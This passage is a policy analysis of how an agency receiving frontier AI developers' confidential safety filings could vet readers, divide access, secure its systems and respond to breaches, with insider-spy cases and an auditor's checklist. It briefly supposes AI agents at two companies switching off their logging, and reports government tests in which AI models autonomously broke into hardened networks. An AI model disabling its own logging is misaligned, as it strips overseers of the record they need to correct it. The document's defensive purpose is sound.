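Under Executive Order 13549 (2010), state officials need a federal agency to sponsor them for a security clearance, and the Department of Homeland Security runs the programme. They normally get Secret at most, unless the sponsor finds that a particular person needs a higher level. Governors can see classified information without a background investigation.

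### What a clearance does not establish

Clearance investigators look for reasons why someone might betray a trust, such as heavy debts or close ties to a foreign government, but they can learn little about what the person will do three years later. The federal government has tried to address this with "continuous vetting", automated checks that alert officials to events such as a cleared employee's arrest. An employee who photographs documents won't be arrested for it until someone catches them, so an arrest alert would come too late to prevent the theft.

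Jack Teixeira held a Top Secret clearance while he maintained computer networks for an Air National Guard intelligence unit in Massachusetts. From 2022 he shared secret documents, many of them about the war in Ukraine, with a group on the chat platform Discord. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison. As far as anyone knows, he was showing off to friends rather than working for a foreign state.

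His job was to keep the network running, which didn't require him to read intelligence about Ukraine. Supervisors had noticed him taking notes on intelligence and told him to stop. The Air Force's inspector general found that people in his chain of command knew of as many as four suspicious incidents, and that some of them deliberately didn't report everything they knew. His clearance probably made the underreporting worse, since colleagues could assume somebody else had already checked him.

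Most staff in a state office therefore need background checks but not clearances. The office could copy the rule for nuclear security plans, which requires readers to pass an FBI fingerprint check and a background check and to have a need to know. A state generally needs a statute that the FBI has approved before it can use the fingerprint records for hiring, so it should check early whether it has one. Two or three officials should also get Secret clearances so that the FBI can share any classified warnings about who is trying to break in.

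### How to divide the access

Need to know only works if someone decides in advance who needs to see which reports. The natural way to divide access is by developer. A team that follows one company learns its habits and asks better questions, and it has no routine reason to open another company's report.

Someone still has to compare the companies. A small group can do this from a table of agreed figures, such as the ranges left after the agency has reduced each report. If something in the table looks odd, the group can ask the team for the relevant paragraph.

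An office of 12 people could handle Larkfield and four other fictional developers, B to E, by having each analyst lead on one company and stand in for a colleague on a second, so every company has two analysts.

| Person | Larkfield | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst 1 | Full | Full | None | None | None |
| Analyst 2 | None | Full | Full | None | None |
| Analyst 3 | None | None | Full | Full | None |
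| Analyst 4 | None | None | None | Full | Full |
| Analyst 5 | Full | None | None | None | Full |
| Head of office | Figures | Figures | Figures | Figures | Figures |
| Comparison analyst | Figures | Figures | Figures | Figures | Figures |
| Lawyer | On request | On request | On request | On request | On request |
| Visiting expert | On request | On request | On request | On request | On request |
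| Administrator 1 | None | None | None | None | None |
| Administrator 2 | None | None | None | None | None |
| Log reviewer | Logs | Logs | Logs | Logs | Logs |

"On request" means that the lawyer or the expert gets one document for one task and loses access when the task ends.

If all 12 people could open everything, there would be 12 × 5 = 60 combinations of a person and a company's full filings, compared with ten on this list. A spy could get all five companies' filings by recruiting any one person in the open office. In the divided office, the spy would have to recruit at least three analysts whose access together covered all five companies.

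Suppose each person has an independent 1% chance per year of selling the files or losing control of their account. In the open office, the chance that at least one of the 12 does so is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%, and any failure exposes all five companies. The expected loss is about 0.57 companies a year. In the divided office, each company depends on two analysts, so its chance of exposure is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%, and the expected loss is 0.1 companies a year. The chance of exposing all five falls to about 0.0005%.

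These figures exclude the documents that the lawyer and the expert open on request. They also hold only if the two administrators can't read the files, which depends on how the agency encrypts them. A thief could still get the comparison table from either of the two people who use it.

Dividing the office also makes it harder to recognize safety problems that affect more than one company. If AI agents at two companies started switching off their logging in the same unusual way, two different teams might each treat it as a local fault. The teams would catch some of these patterns if they held a short weekly meeting to describe incidents without naming companies or sharing documents. With so few companies, colleagues would often guess which one was meant, but they would not have the report.

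### Approval for exports and review of the logs

Nobody should be able to copy many filings alone. The agency could require a second person's approval for any export that contains more than one document or covers more than one company. The approver should work outside the team that made the request, see the list of files, and write down the reason.

The US National Security Agency announced a two-person rule for its system administrators in 2013, after Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as one, copied a huge number of secret files. The rule also helps against outsiders, because one stolen password is no longer enough. It fails if the second person approves requests out of habit. An agency that receives perhaps 60 summaries a year should hardly ever need a bulk export, so the approver should notice a request for one.

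The person who reviews the access logs should report to someone outside the office, such as the department's inspector general. The reviewer doesn't need to read the reports, only to compare the document numbers in the log with the analysts' tasks that week. The reviewer should ask about an analyst who opens last year's reports for no obvious reason, or who reads far more than usual after handing in their notice.

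Logs are much weaker against someone who reads only what the job allows. Ana Montes, an analyst at the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for about 16 years before the FBI arrested her in 2001. The Cubans had recruited her before the agency hired her, and she later passed a lie-detector test. She mostly memorised documents at work and typed them up at home. A log of her reading would have looked like a conscientious analyst's. An agency's best protection against such a person is to limit how much any one analyst may read.

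### Hiring people who understand the reports

Few people can tell from a developer's report whether its figures make sense, and the developers pay most of them far more than a government can. At a House hearing in July 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the experts needed to test models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted to bring them in for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Short stays are probably the only realistic way to get some of these people, but they also mean that newcomers keep learning what is in the agency's files and then returning to the industry.

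He was speaking of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which might receive the filings if Congress moved reporting to Washington. The government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has lost staff, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

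The centre's leadership has been unstable too. Its director, Collin Burns, had to resign in April 2026 after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor left after three months. An agency that turns away everyone who has worked for a developer will lose many of the people best able to read the reports. It would do better to hire them and restrict which files they can open.

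It has also become less clear who runs the centre. The administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House and have them report to Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report in The Information. If the centre held filings, both could claim a need to know, so the access list would have to name one official who can refuse access.

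Marc Gilman, the deputy director New York's office hired in September, used to run compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Theta Lake isn't a frontier developer, so he has no obvious conflict of interest in reading frontier developers' filings. The state has budgeted $10.4 million to carry out the RAISE Act, including IT systems and staff, but has not said how large the office will be (Finance.ua, *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*). California's SB 53 sets neither a minimum number of readers nor a standard for vetting them. The European AI Office is much bigger, with more than 125 staff in 2025 by the Commission's count, but many of them work on research funding and industrial policy rather than safety reports.

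### Conflicts of interest and the return to industry

Conflict-of-interest rules are mostly meant to prevent favouritism. A US federal employee commits a crime by working on a matter that affects their own financial interests, which can include shares in a former employer or a job they are negotiating. Federal ethics rules also generally bar new employees from working on matters involving a company they worked for in the past year.

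These rules do less to prevent leaks, and can even restrict access to the wrong filings. Suppose a researcher joins the agency from Larkfield for a year and then goes back. The ethics office would bar her from Larkfield's filings, which she could largely have written herself, but let her read those of its four competitors. Even if she never means to pass anything on, she can't forget that a rival got its efficiency gain from a new text filter. Someone who expects to return to a developer should help in other ways, for example by designing the reporting form or teaching analysts how training runs work. The visiting expert on the access list should come from a university or a national laboratory.

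Most rules on what officials may do after they leave have a similar gap. New York bars former state employees from appearing before their old agency for two years, and California has a comparable one-year rule for many officials, but neither rule stops an analyst from taking a job at a developer right after leaving. EU officials, by contrast, must tell their institution about any new job in the two years after they leave, and the institution can forbid the job if it conflicts with their recent work.

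American bank supervisors have a stricter rule. A senior examiner who has overseen a bank can't work for it for a year after leaving the agency. An AI agency could easily apply this rule to the two companies on each analyst's list. That would remove the temptation to go easy on a future employer, but the analyst could still take Larkfield's secrets to company C. A ban on working anywhere in the industry would close that gap but scare off most recruits. A better compromise seems to be paid leave before the new job starts, lasting about as long as the latest filings stay sensitive. For most of Larkfield's entries, that would be around six months.

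### When vetting leaves the reports unread

Strict vetting can keep the reports from being read in time. Suppose an office in New York required a Top Secret clearance for every reader and hired its first analyst on 1 January 2027. If the clearance took the average of 148 days, it would arrive on 29 May, but summaries for the first quarter are due by 30 April, and an incident report could arrive at any time. If it took 243 days, the average for contractors, the analyst couldn't start reading until 1 September, after the second quarter's summaries had also arrived.

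Many AI researchers in the United States are also foreign citizens, who generally can't get a clearance at all.

Federal agencies deal with such delays by letting people start work after a preliminary decision based on quick checks, such as fingerprints. About 80% of new workers start this way, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), though only about half of agencies supplied data. An AI agency could do the same and give newcomers access to only the less sensitive fields until the full check is finished.

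In California, the delay might go unnoticed. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review developers' incident reports, but the section that sets up the reporting channel, as published by Counsel Stack, doesn't tell it to review the internal-use summaries. Summaries that nobody reads don't benefit the public, but a spy could still learn everything in them, so an office that can't find enough vetted readers should ask for fewer reports.

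### Signs that access is slipping

Shared accounts are the easiest fault to spot. If the log shows that "intake-desk" opened Larkfield's report at 9 p.m., the reviewer can't tell which of the account's four users did it, and none of them has much reason to be careful with the password. The agency should give everyone, including temporary staff, their own account.

Access that outlasts a job is more common and harder to notice, because nothing goes wrong on the day the person leaves. A lawyer who moves to another department in March may still be able to open the files in October. The agency should compare its list of accounts with the payroll and each contractor's current staff list once a month. Contractors need particular attention because the agency may never hear that one of their employees has left, and because an intruder used a contractor's login to get into OPM.

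Temporary permissions also tend to become permanent. An analyst covers for a sick colleague and keeps the extra access in case it happens again. After two years of this, half the office can open everything. Counting the pairs of person and company with access each quarter would show the problem early. In the 12-person office the count should stay near ten, and a rise to 25 would mean the access list no longer matches who can read which company's reports.

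## Security standards for the systems, and what to do after a breach

An agency has to decide whom it wants to keep out before it can choose its defences sensibly. A lone amateur and a foreign intelligence service might both attack the portal where developers file their reports, but a defence that stops the amateur may hardly slow the intelligence service.

RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, grades security by the strongest attacker that a system can probably stop.

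| Level | Attacker | People and time for one operation | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state services on ordinary operations | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million |
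| SL5 | The strongest states on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

Insiders have far less money than a syndicate, but they start with access.

### The level that a repository needs

RAND estimates that the most capable countries can each run more than 100 SL4-type operations a year. An intelligence service with that capacity could easily assign one to an archive that covers every leading developer. That operation's budget would be about the same as the $10.4 million New York has set aside to carry out the whole RAISE Act.

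A repository that describes how developers protect their weights should therefore aim for SL4. If the agency has reduced its filings to ranges and short findings, SL3 with a few of the stricter measures seems reasonable. The strongest states carry out only a handful of the operations that SL5 is meant to stop, and those would probably target the developers themselves.

An agency can keep its filings on systems disconnected from the internet, so they should be easier to protect than model weights, which a company has to keep running for customers. RAND was writing about weights in 2024 when it considered SL5 out of reach and thought that nobody could defend an internet-connected system against the strongest states.

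Filings are harder to protect than weights in another respect, because they are much smaller. A leading model takes up terabytes, so a device that limits how fast data can leave would slow its theft, but the device would be useless for a ten-page report. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same five levels to research know-how, which leaks in much the same way as a filing. At SL3 they add sensitivity labels, document tracking and a ban on removable storage. At SL4 they add disconnected networks, copies that expire and a rule that people may only access material in pairs. At SL5 nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

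"Securing AI Model Weights" warns that SL4 and SL5 would probably reshape how an AI company works. The experts consulted for it disagreed about physical measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms. Those from intelligence agencies mostly thought the measures essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money. The choice should be easier for a repository, which has to protect one reading room instead of a company's whole research campus.

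RAND also recommends independent layers of defence, two at SL3 and four at SL4. If each layer fails one time in ten, an attacker gets through two layers 1% of the time and through four 0.01% of the time. But if one administrator's password can switch off all four, the attacker needs only that password.

### How AI has strengthened attackers

RAND's budgets date from 2024, and AI has since made some attacks much cheaper. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, builds simulated company networks for AI systems to attack. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a 32-step attack on one of these networks, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the same attack.

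According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the length of the hacking tasks that AI models could complete doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024, and the newest models then exceeded that trend. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that models also got further into an attack as the computing budget grew, with no sign of levelling off.

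Those networks were weakly defended. AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that these two OpenAI models had broken in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

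Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the limits of the test. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was monitoring the network, and the software lacked recent patches. A misconfigured router also gave the models a head start. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned that the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. These are serious limits, although a small state office may also have nobody monitoring its network overnight.

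RAND's amateur with $1,000 could afford five attempts, at $168 each, on a network like Zero Energy. For now the amateur would also need a way around OpenAI's safeguards. That may change soon, because anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's finding that such models trail the best closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten. If that gap held, an open model could match the December result between about April and July 2027, within months of New York's first quarterly summaries.

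The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) names the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK department as recent targets of AI-assisted attacks. The Commission is the most relevant here because its AI Office receives the European filings. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline* (2026), a spokesperson said the attackers had used a publicly available AI tool. The press accounts mention a staff payslip system and a training website, but not the AI Office's files.

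Defenders can use the same models. In a two-week exercise, AISI had AI models look for configuration mistakes in a test version of its cloud platform, and found and fixed several real ones. A receiving agency could do this with its portal, as long as it loaded the test version with dummy filings.

### The standards an agency could adopt

Governments already have several security standards that would suit a repository, but most of them bind only certain organisations.

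| Standard | What it requires | Whom it binds | Attacker it has in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal high-impact baseline (the FISMA law and NIST SP 800-53) | 370 controls and enhancements, plus formal approval of each system | Federal agencies, and contractors running systems for them | None in particular |
| NIST SP 800-171 | 110 requirements in the 2020 edition, 97 in the 2024 edition | Outside organisations that hold controlled unclassified information, through their contracts | None in particular |
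| NIST SP 800-172 | 35 further requirements in the 2021 edition, such as approval by two people for critical operations | Contractors on critical programmes, if the contract says so | Skilled and persistent attackers, including foreign states |
| FedRAMP High | About 410 controls and an independent assessment | Cloud suppliers to federal agencies | None in particular |
| Classified networks | Approved encryption, accredited rooms and cleared users | Federal agencies and cleared contractors | Foreign intelligence services |
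| EU Regulation 2023/2841 | A risk-management framework, a security plan, a self-assessment at least every two years and incident reports | EU institutions, except for systems that handle EU classified information | Whatever each institution's risk assessment identifies |
| California's State Administrative Manual | Controls based on NIST SP 800-53, and regular outside assessments | Most state agencies, including the Office of Emergency Services | None in particular |

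The US standards institute, NIST, uses "high impact" in its main catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to describe how much harm a breach would do, not how skilled the attacker is. An agency could therefore meet the whole high-impact baseline without knowing whether it would stop a foreign intelligence service.

RAND roughly matches government standards to its security levels. It lists SP 800-171 among the measures for SL3, FedRAMP High for SL4, and protection equal to that for the most restricted Top Secret material for SL5. Each is one of dozens of measures, so a cloud supplier's FedRAMP High certificate does not by itself put an agency at SL4. The certificate also covers only the supplier's service. The agency still decides who gets an administrative account, the kind of account that the intruder at the OCC, a bank regulator, controlled.

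The New York Department of Financial Services' cybersecurity regulation applies to the banks and insurers that the department supervises, but not to the department itself. The office that receives the AI filings instead follows the state's general IT security policies.

A state office should adopt the high baseline of SP 800-53, add the SP 800-172 requirements that deal with foreign states, and keep the filings on a disconnected network. California's rules already build on SP 800-53, and a federal office would have to use it. Hundreds of controls are a lot for an office of 12 people, but many are simple to apply to five computers in one locked room. The parent department can supply others, such as guards and fire protection. The office should check those itself, since a failure in the parent department would also be a failure in the repository.

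Classified networks offer the strongest protection against outsiders, though only federal material can go on them. They don't stop a determined insider. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from the Secret network onto discs.

### What makes a standard more than paperwork

OPM was subject to the federal rules when it lost the background investigation records, yet it ran some of its major systems without valid approval. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examined seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, to find out why some work better than others. It concluded that a regime needs capable leadership, clear requirements, checks on compliance and means of enforcement. If any of these is weak, organisations comply less and leave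 more gaps in their security.

The same test of requirements, checks and enforcement that was meant for rules on AI developers is also useful for the agency. Requirements are the easiest, since the agency can copy them. Checks are harder, because an office that inspects its own security will tend to pass itself. Enforcement is hardest, since fining a public office mostly moves taxpayers' money around. A better penalty would be to let the system's approval expire after a year. If an outside assessor had not renewed it by then, the portal would stop accepting filings, and the head of the office would have to explain why to the legislature.

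The strictest model that Mitch and colleagues describe would make high-risk developers submit security plans and quarterly risk reports to a new federal institute. They rate it highest for security, and it may well improve the developers' defences. It would also create a repository of material that needs SL4 protection, so a legislature that chose this model should fund that protection as well as the institute.

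### One filing from upload to deletion

Suppose Larkfield finishes its summary for the first quarter of 2027 on 28 April.

Larkfield encrypts the file on its own computer before sending it. The agency has already created a pair of linked keys on a machine that never goes online. Anyone can lock a file with the public key, but only the private key opens it, and the agency keeps that on hardware tokens in a safe. An intruder who takes over the portal therefore can't read the files. The portal can't check their contents either, so Larkfield has to run the error checks itself. The most common mistake is to publish the public key only on the portal, where an intruder could replace it with their own. Larkfield should instead receive the key in person, or confirm it by phone with an official it knows.

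The agency should use one of the encryption methods that NIST standardised in 2024 to withstand quantum computers, because a foreign intelligence service can store an encrypted file now and decrypt it years later. Larkfield should also sign the file digitally. If an intruder changed a sentence in the agency's copy, the signature would no longer match.

The portal should accept the file, issue a receipt number and do nothing else. This will inconvenience developers, who won't be able to look up what they sent. But portals usually fail when someone adds helpful features, such as a copy of last quarter's form to save typing. Even a bare portal reveals when developers upload files, and an unscheduled upload at midnight suggests an incident. Developers could hide this by each sending a file of the same size every day, most of them blank.

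An official then moves the file to the isolated network and deletes it from the portal. A data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction, can automate the transfer but may cost tens of thousands of dollars. With about 60 filings a year, an official could instead carry each one across on a write-once disc. This takes staff time, and someone must be on call at weekends for incident reports. The usual mistake is to use a reusable USB stick, which can carry malicious software in and filings out. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably reached its disconnected target that way.

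Analysts read the reports on terminals with no wireless connection, in a room where phones are not allowed. They can't do this work from home, which will put off some recruits. Each report should open only with the tokens of the two analysts who cover that company, so that an administrator can repair a terminal without being able to read the reports on it. A dishonest administrator could still install software that records the screen, so a second person should approve every change to the terminals. Security usually fails through analysts' own notes, which they carry out of the room or copy into an email.

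Search is a security risk because a full-text index is a second copy of every filing, often with weaker protection than the original. An office with so few reports can manage with a list of document numbers, dates and companies, though an analyst looking for every mention of a phrase will have to open the reports one by one. The usual mistake is to add an AI assistant that can read everything. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that such tools can show users information they are not permitted to see.

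The agency needs only one backup, encrypted, offline and in another building. If it lost both copies, it could ask Larkfield for the original and check the signature. The usual problem with backups is that the parent department's automatic system copies everything it can reach and keeps the copies for years. The agency can guard against this by encrypting each quarter's filings with a new key. When the retention period ends, it destroys that quarter's key, which makes every remaining copy unreadable, including any that officials have forgotten. It must also destroy any spare copies of the key, and separately destroy any notes or printouts.

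Email should carry only notices such as "document 0417 has arrived". The mail system can automatically block attachments from developers' addresses. These restrictions will annoy lawyers on both sides. Such rules usually fail when someone makes an exception for one urgent document and the exception becomes routine.

### Which controls would have helped before

The earlier breaches show which of these controls deserve the money first.

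| Breach | Control that would probably have helped | Control that would have done little |
|---|---|---|
| OPM, 2014–15 | A second proof of identity at login, before the intruder arrived; isolating old files | Encryption that unlocks for anyone who logs in |
| EDGAR, 2016 | Deleting test filings at once | Stronger passwords, since the hacker allegedly bypassed the login |
| OCC, 2023–25 | Keeping reports out of email; an alarm when one account opens many mailboxes | A more secure upload portal |
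| CISA, 2024 | Encryption with keys stored elsewhere, which seems to have worked | Faster patching, if the intruder used the flaws known that month, because Ivanti had no patch yet |
| Treasury, 2024 | Reading terminals without remote support | Encrypted hard disks, which are already unlocked while someone is working |
| Medicare statistics portal, 2026 | Keeping confidential files off the web server | Background checks on staff |

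An isolated network would have helped in most of these cases, but it would not stop an analyst who memorises documents, as Ana Montes did.

### Noticing a theft

Marker documents are false records that no honest reader has a reason to use. For example, the agency could store a filing from an invented developer that lists an invented security contact with a working email address. An email to that address would show that the file had leaked. This works even on an isolated network, where a hidden alarm in the file couldn't send a signal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also list "canary traps", in which each reader gets slightly different wording so that the agency can trace a leaked passage to the copy it came from.

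The reviewer who checks the access logs should keep a list of the markers on paper. The markers should not change any figure that officials rely on. Receiving no messages at the address is only weak evidence that there was no breach, because a careful spy may never write to it.

Limiting how many reports an analyst can open each day is a cheaper safeguard. An analyst who covers two companies can reach 16 quarterly reports if the agency keeps them for two years. Without a limit, the analyst could copy them all in minutes. With a limit of three documents a day, copying them would take six working days, so whoever reviews the access logs each week would have at least one chance to notice before the analyst finished. The limit should count documents rather than megabytes, since the files are small. It will occasionally delay an analyst during a real emergency, so a second official should be able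 to lift it for a day.

### Telling the developers

The law might not require the agency to tell Larkfield about the breach. State breach-notification laws mostly protect residents' personal information, such as Social Security numbers, and a stolen description of a company's defences contains little of that. Federal agencies must tell Congress about a major incident within seven days. Under Regulation 2023/2841, EU institutions must warn CERT-EU, their shared cybersecurity service, within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, and send a fuller notification within 72 hours. A reporting law should also set a deadline for the agency to notify developers.

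The Commission's recent experience is a warning. It detected the attack on 22 October 2026, confirmed it on 26 October and made it public on 19 November, 28 days after detection and the same day Politico reported it. Kovacs's *European Commission Uncovers Data Breach in Cyberattack Investigation* (2026) reports that the Commission later found the attack had exposed the names and email addresses of users of EU Academy, its training website. The Commission did not contact those users individually. IT Masters Mag's *Comisión Europea confirma ciberataque asistido por AI* (2026) reports that the Commission put a general notice on the website, though users had already been told not to log in until January.

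A repository has perhaps 15 companies to tell, so officials could phone them all in an hour. This timetable would be demanding but realistic:

| Time after a credible warning | What the agency does |
|---|---|
| One hour | Disconnects the affected systems, leaves them switched on for investigators and saves the logs |
| Four hours | Phones federal cybersecurity officials and the other agencies that hold similar filings |
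| 24 hours | Phones every developer whose filings the intruder could have reached, even if nobody has confirmed a theft |
| 72 hours | Gives each developer a list of its own documents at risk and the earliest date on which someone could have taken them |
| Every week until the case closes | Tells developers what investigators have learned, including anything that turned out to be wrong |
| 30 days | Sends the legislature a written account and publishes a version without the sensitive details |

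The best argument for waiting to notify developers is that investigators may want to watch the intruder. OPM did this with one intruder, X1, and missed a second, X2. During any delay, Larkfield would be guarding its weights with defences that a foreign service might already have studied. Investigators should be able to delay notification only if a named official agrees in writing, and for no more than 72 hours. Nobody should use the agency's email to notify developers, because the intruder may be reading it.

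Some warnings will also turn out to be false. A developer that spends a weekend changing passwords for nothing will be irritated, but learning about a real theft months later would be much worse.

Officials should rehearse all this at least twice a year, and one rehearsal should start without notice on a Friday evening. They should keep the developers' phone numbers on paper. They should also test the public inbox for security tips, since OpenAI's warning to Services Australia sat unnoticed in such an inbox.

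### What a developer should change

If someone steals Larkfield's security description, Larkfield should deal first with whatever the thief could use soonest. It can replace passwords and access keys the same day, and require human review of every change its coding agents make to training code. It should then fix any fault mentioned in the filing, such as the gap in its monitoring.

The five people who can approve a copy of the weights need a warning that a foreign intelligence service may approach them. Larkfield could give the job to other employees, but the original five would still know how the system works, so they would need support for longer than a few weeks.

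Larkfield can't quickly move a data centre, but it can post guards at the site that lacks exit checks, move the weights to the better-protected site if there is room, and change the alarms so that the stolen description is no longer accurate. Its security team should also search its own logs back to the earliest possible date of the theft, because the thief may have already used the description. Larkfield has no similar remedy for a stolen research technique, because it can't make a rival forget it.

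### Whether filing should pause

The agency should close the breached reporting channel but still require developers to report. If reporting stopped during the repairs, a developer could have a serious incident without telling anyone, and a company that disliked reporting would benefit from long repairs.

Larkfield can delay submitting routine summaries. It could still finish its summary on time, sign it and keep it, and an official could read it at Larkfield's office. The California and New York laws allow this, since neither requires a three-month schedule. Incident reports have fixed deadlines, so Larkfield should phone the agency and have someone deliver the report by hand.

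Filing through the portal should resume once an outside tester has confirmed that the attackers' way in is closed and the agency has issued new keys. This can take time. EU Academy is offline from 11 November 2026 to 14 January 2027 while the Commission rebuilds it, though the Commission has not said whether the attack is the reason. The agency should renew the pause in writing every 30 days so that it doesn't become permanent by default.

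### A checklist for an outside auditor

An auditor should test the agency's security rather than just read its policies, because OPM had policies and was still breached. The checks below use dummy filings wherever possible, so the auditor rarely needs to see a real one. Several follow the NCSC's December 2026 advice, including its advice to fix flaws within hours, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026). The finished audit lists the agency's weaknesses, so it should be stored on the isolated network with the filings.

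| What the auditor checks | Evidence that proves it |
|---|---|
| The agency has decided which attacker to stop | A signed decision for each type of filing, no older than 2026, since the NCSC treats earlier cyber-risk analyses as outdated |
| The portal can't reveal filings | The auditor uploads a dummy filing, gets full control of the portal and still can't read it |
| Developers have the right public key | Two developers read out the key's short identifying code by phone, and it matches the offline computer |
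| The isolated network really is isolated | The auditor traces every cable, tests every port and scans the room for wireless signals |
| A password alone opens nothing | Password-only logins fail for a staff account, a contractor's account and an account that software uses |
| Administrators can't read filings | An administrator tries to open a dummy filing while the auditor watches |
| Analysts can open only their own companies' reports | An analyst tries another company's dummy report, the terminal refuses, and the log records the attempt |
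| Staff fix urgent flaws within hours | Release and installation times for the last five urgent patches to internet-facing systems |
| Filings have not spread to email or shared drives | A search of every mailbox and drive for a code that the agency prints on every form finds nothing |
| Deleted filings are gone | The auditor picks five deleted documents and can't recover them from any backup |
| Someone reads the logs | An analyst breaks the daily limit on the auditor's instructions, and the reviewer asks about it within a week |
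| Marker documents work | The auditor writes to the invented contact and measures how long the agency takes to react |
| Outside warnings reach a person | The auditor sends a message to the security inbox on a Saturday and records the time of the reply |
| The agency can reach every developer | Officials call every number on the paper list, and a person with authority answers within an hour |
| Skilled outsiders have attacked the system | A full report, less than a year old, from testers who know state attackers' methods and used current AI models, with a repair date for each fault |
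| Someone can stop the intake | The record of a rehearsal in which a named official closed the portal and developers filed by another route |
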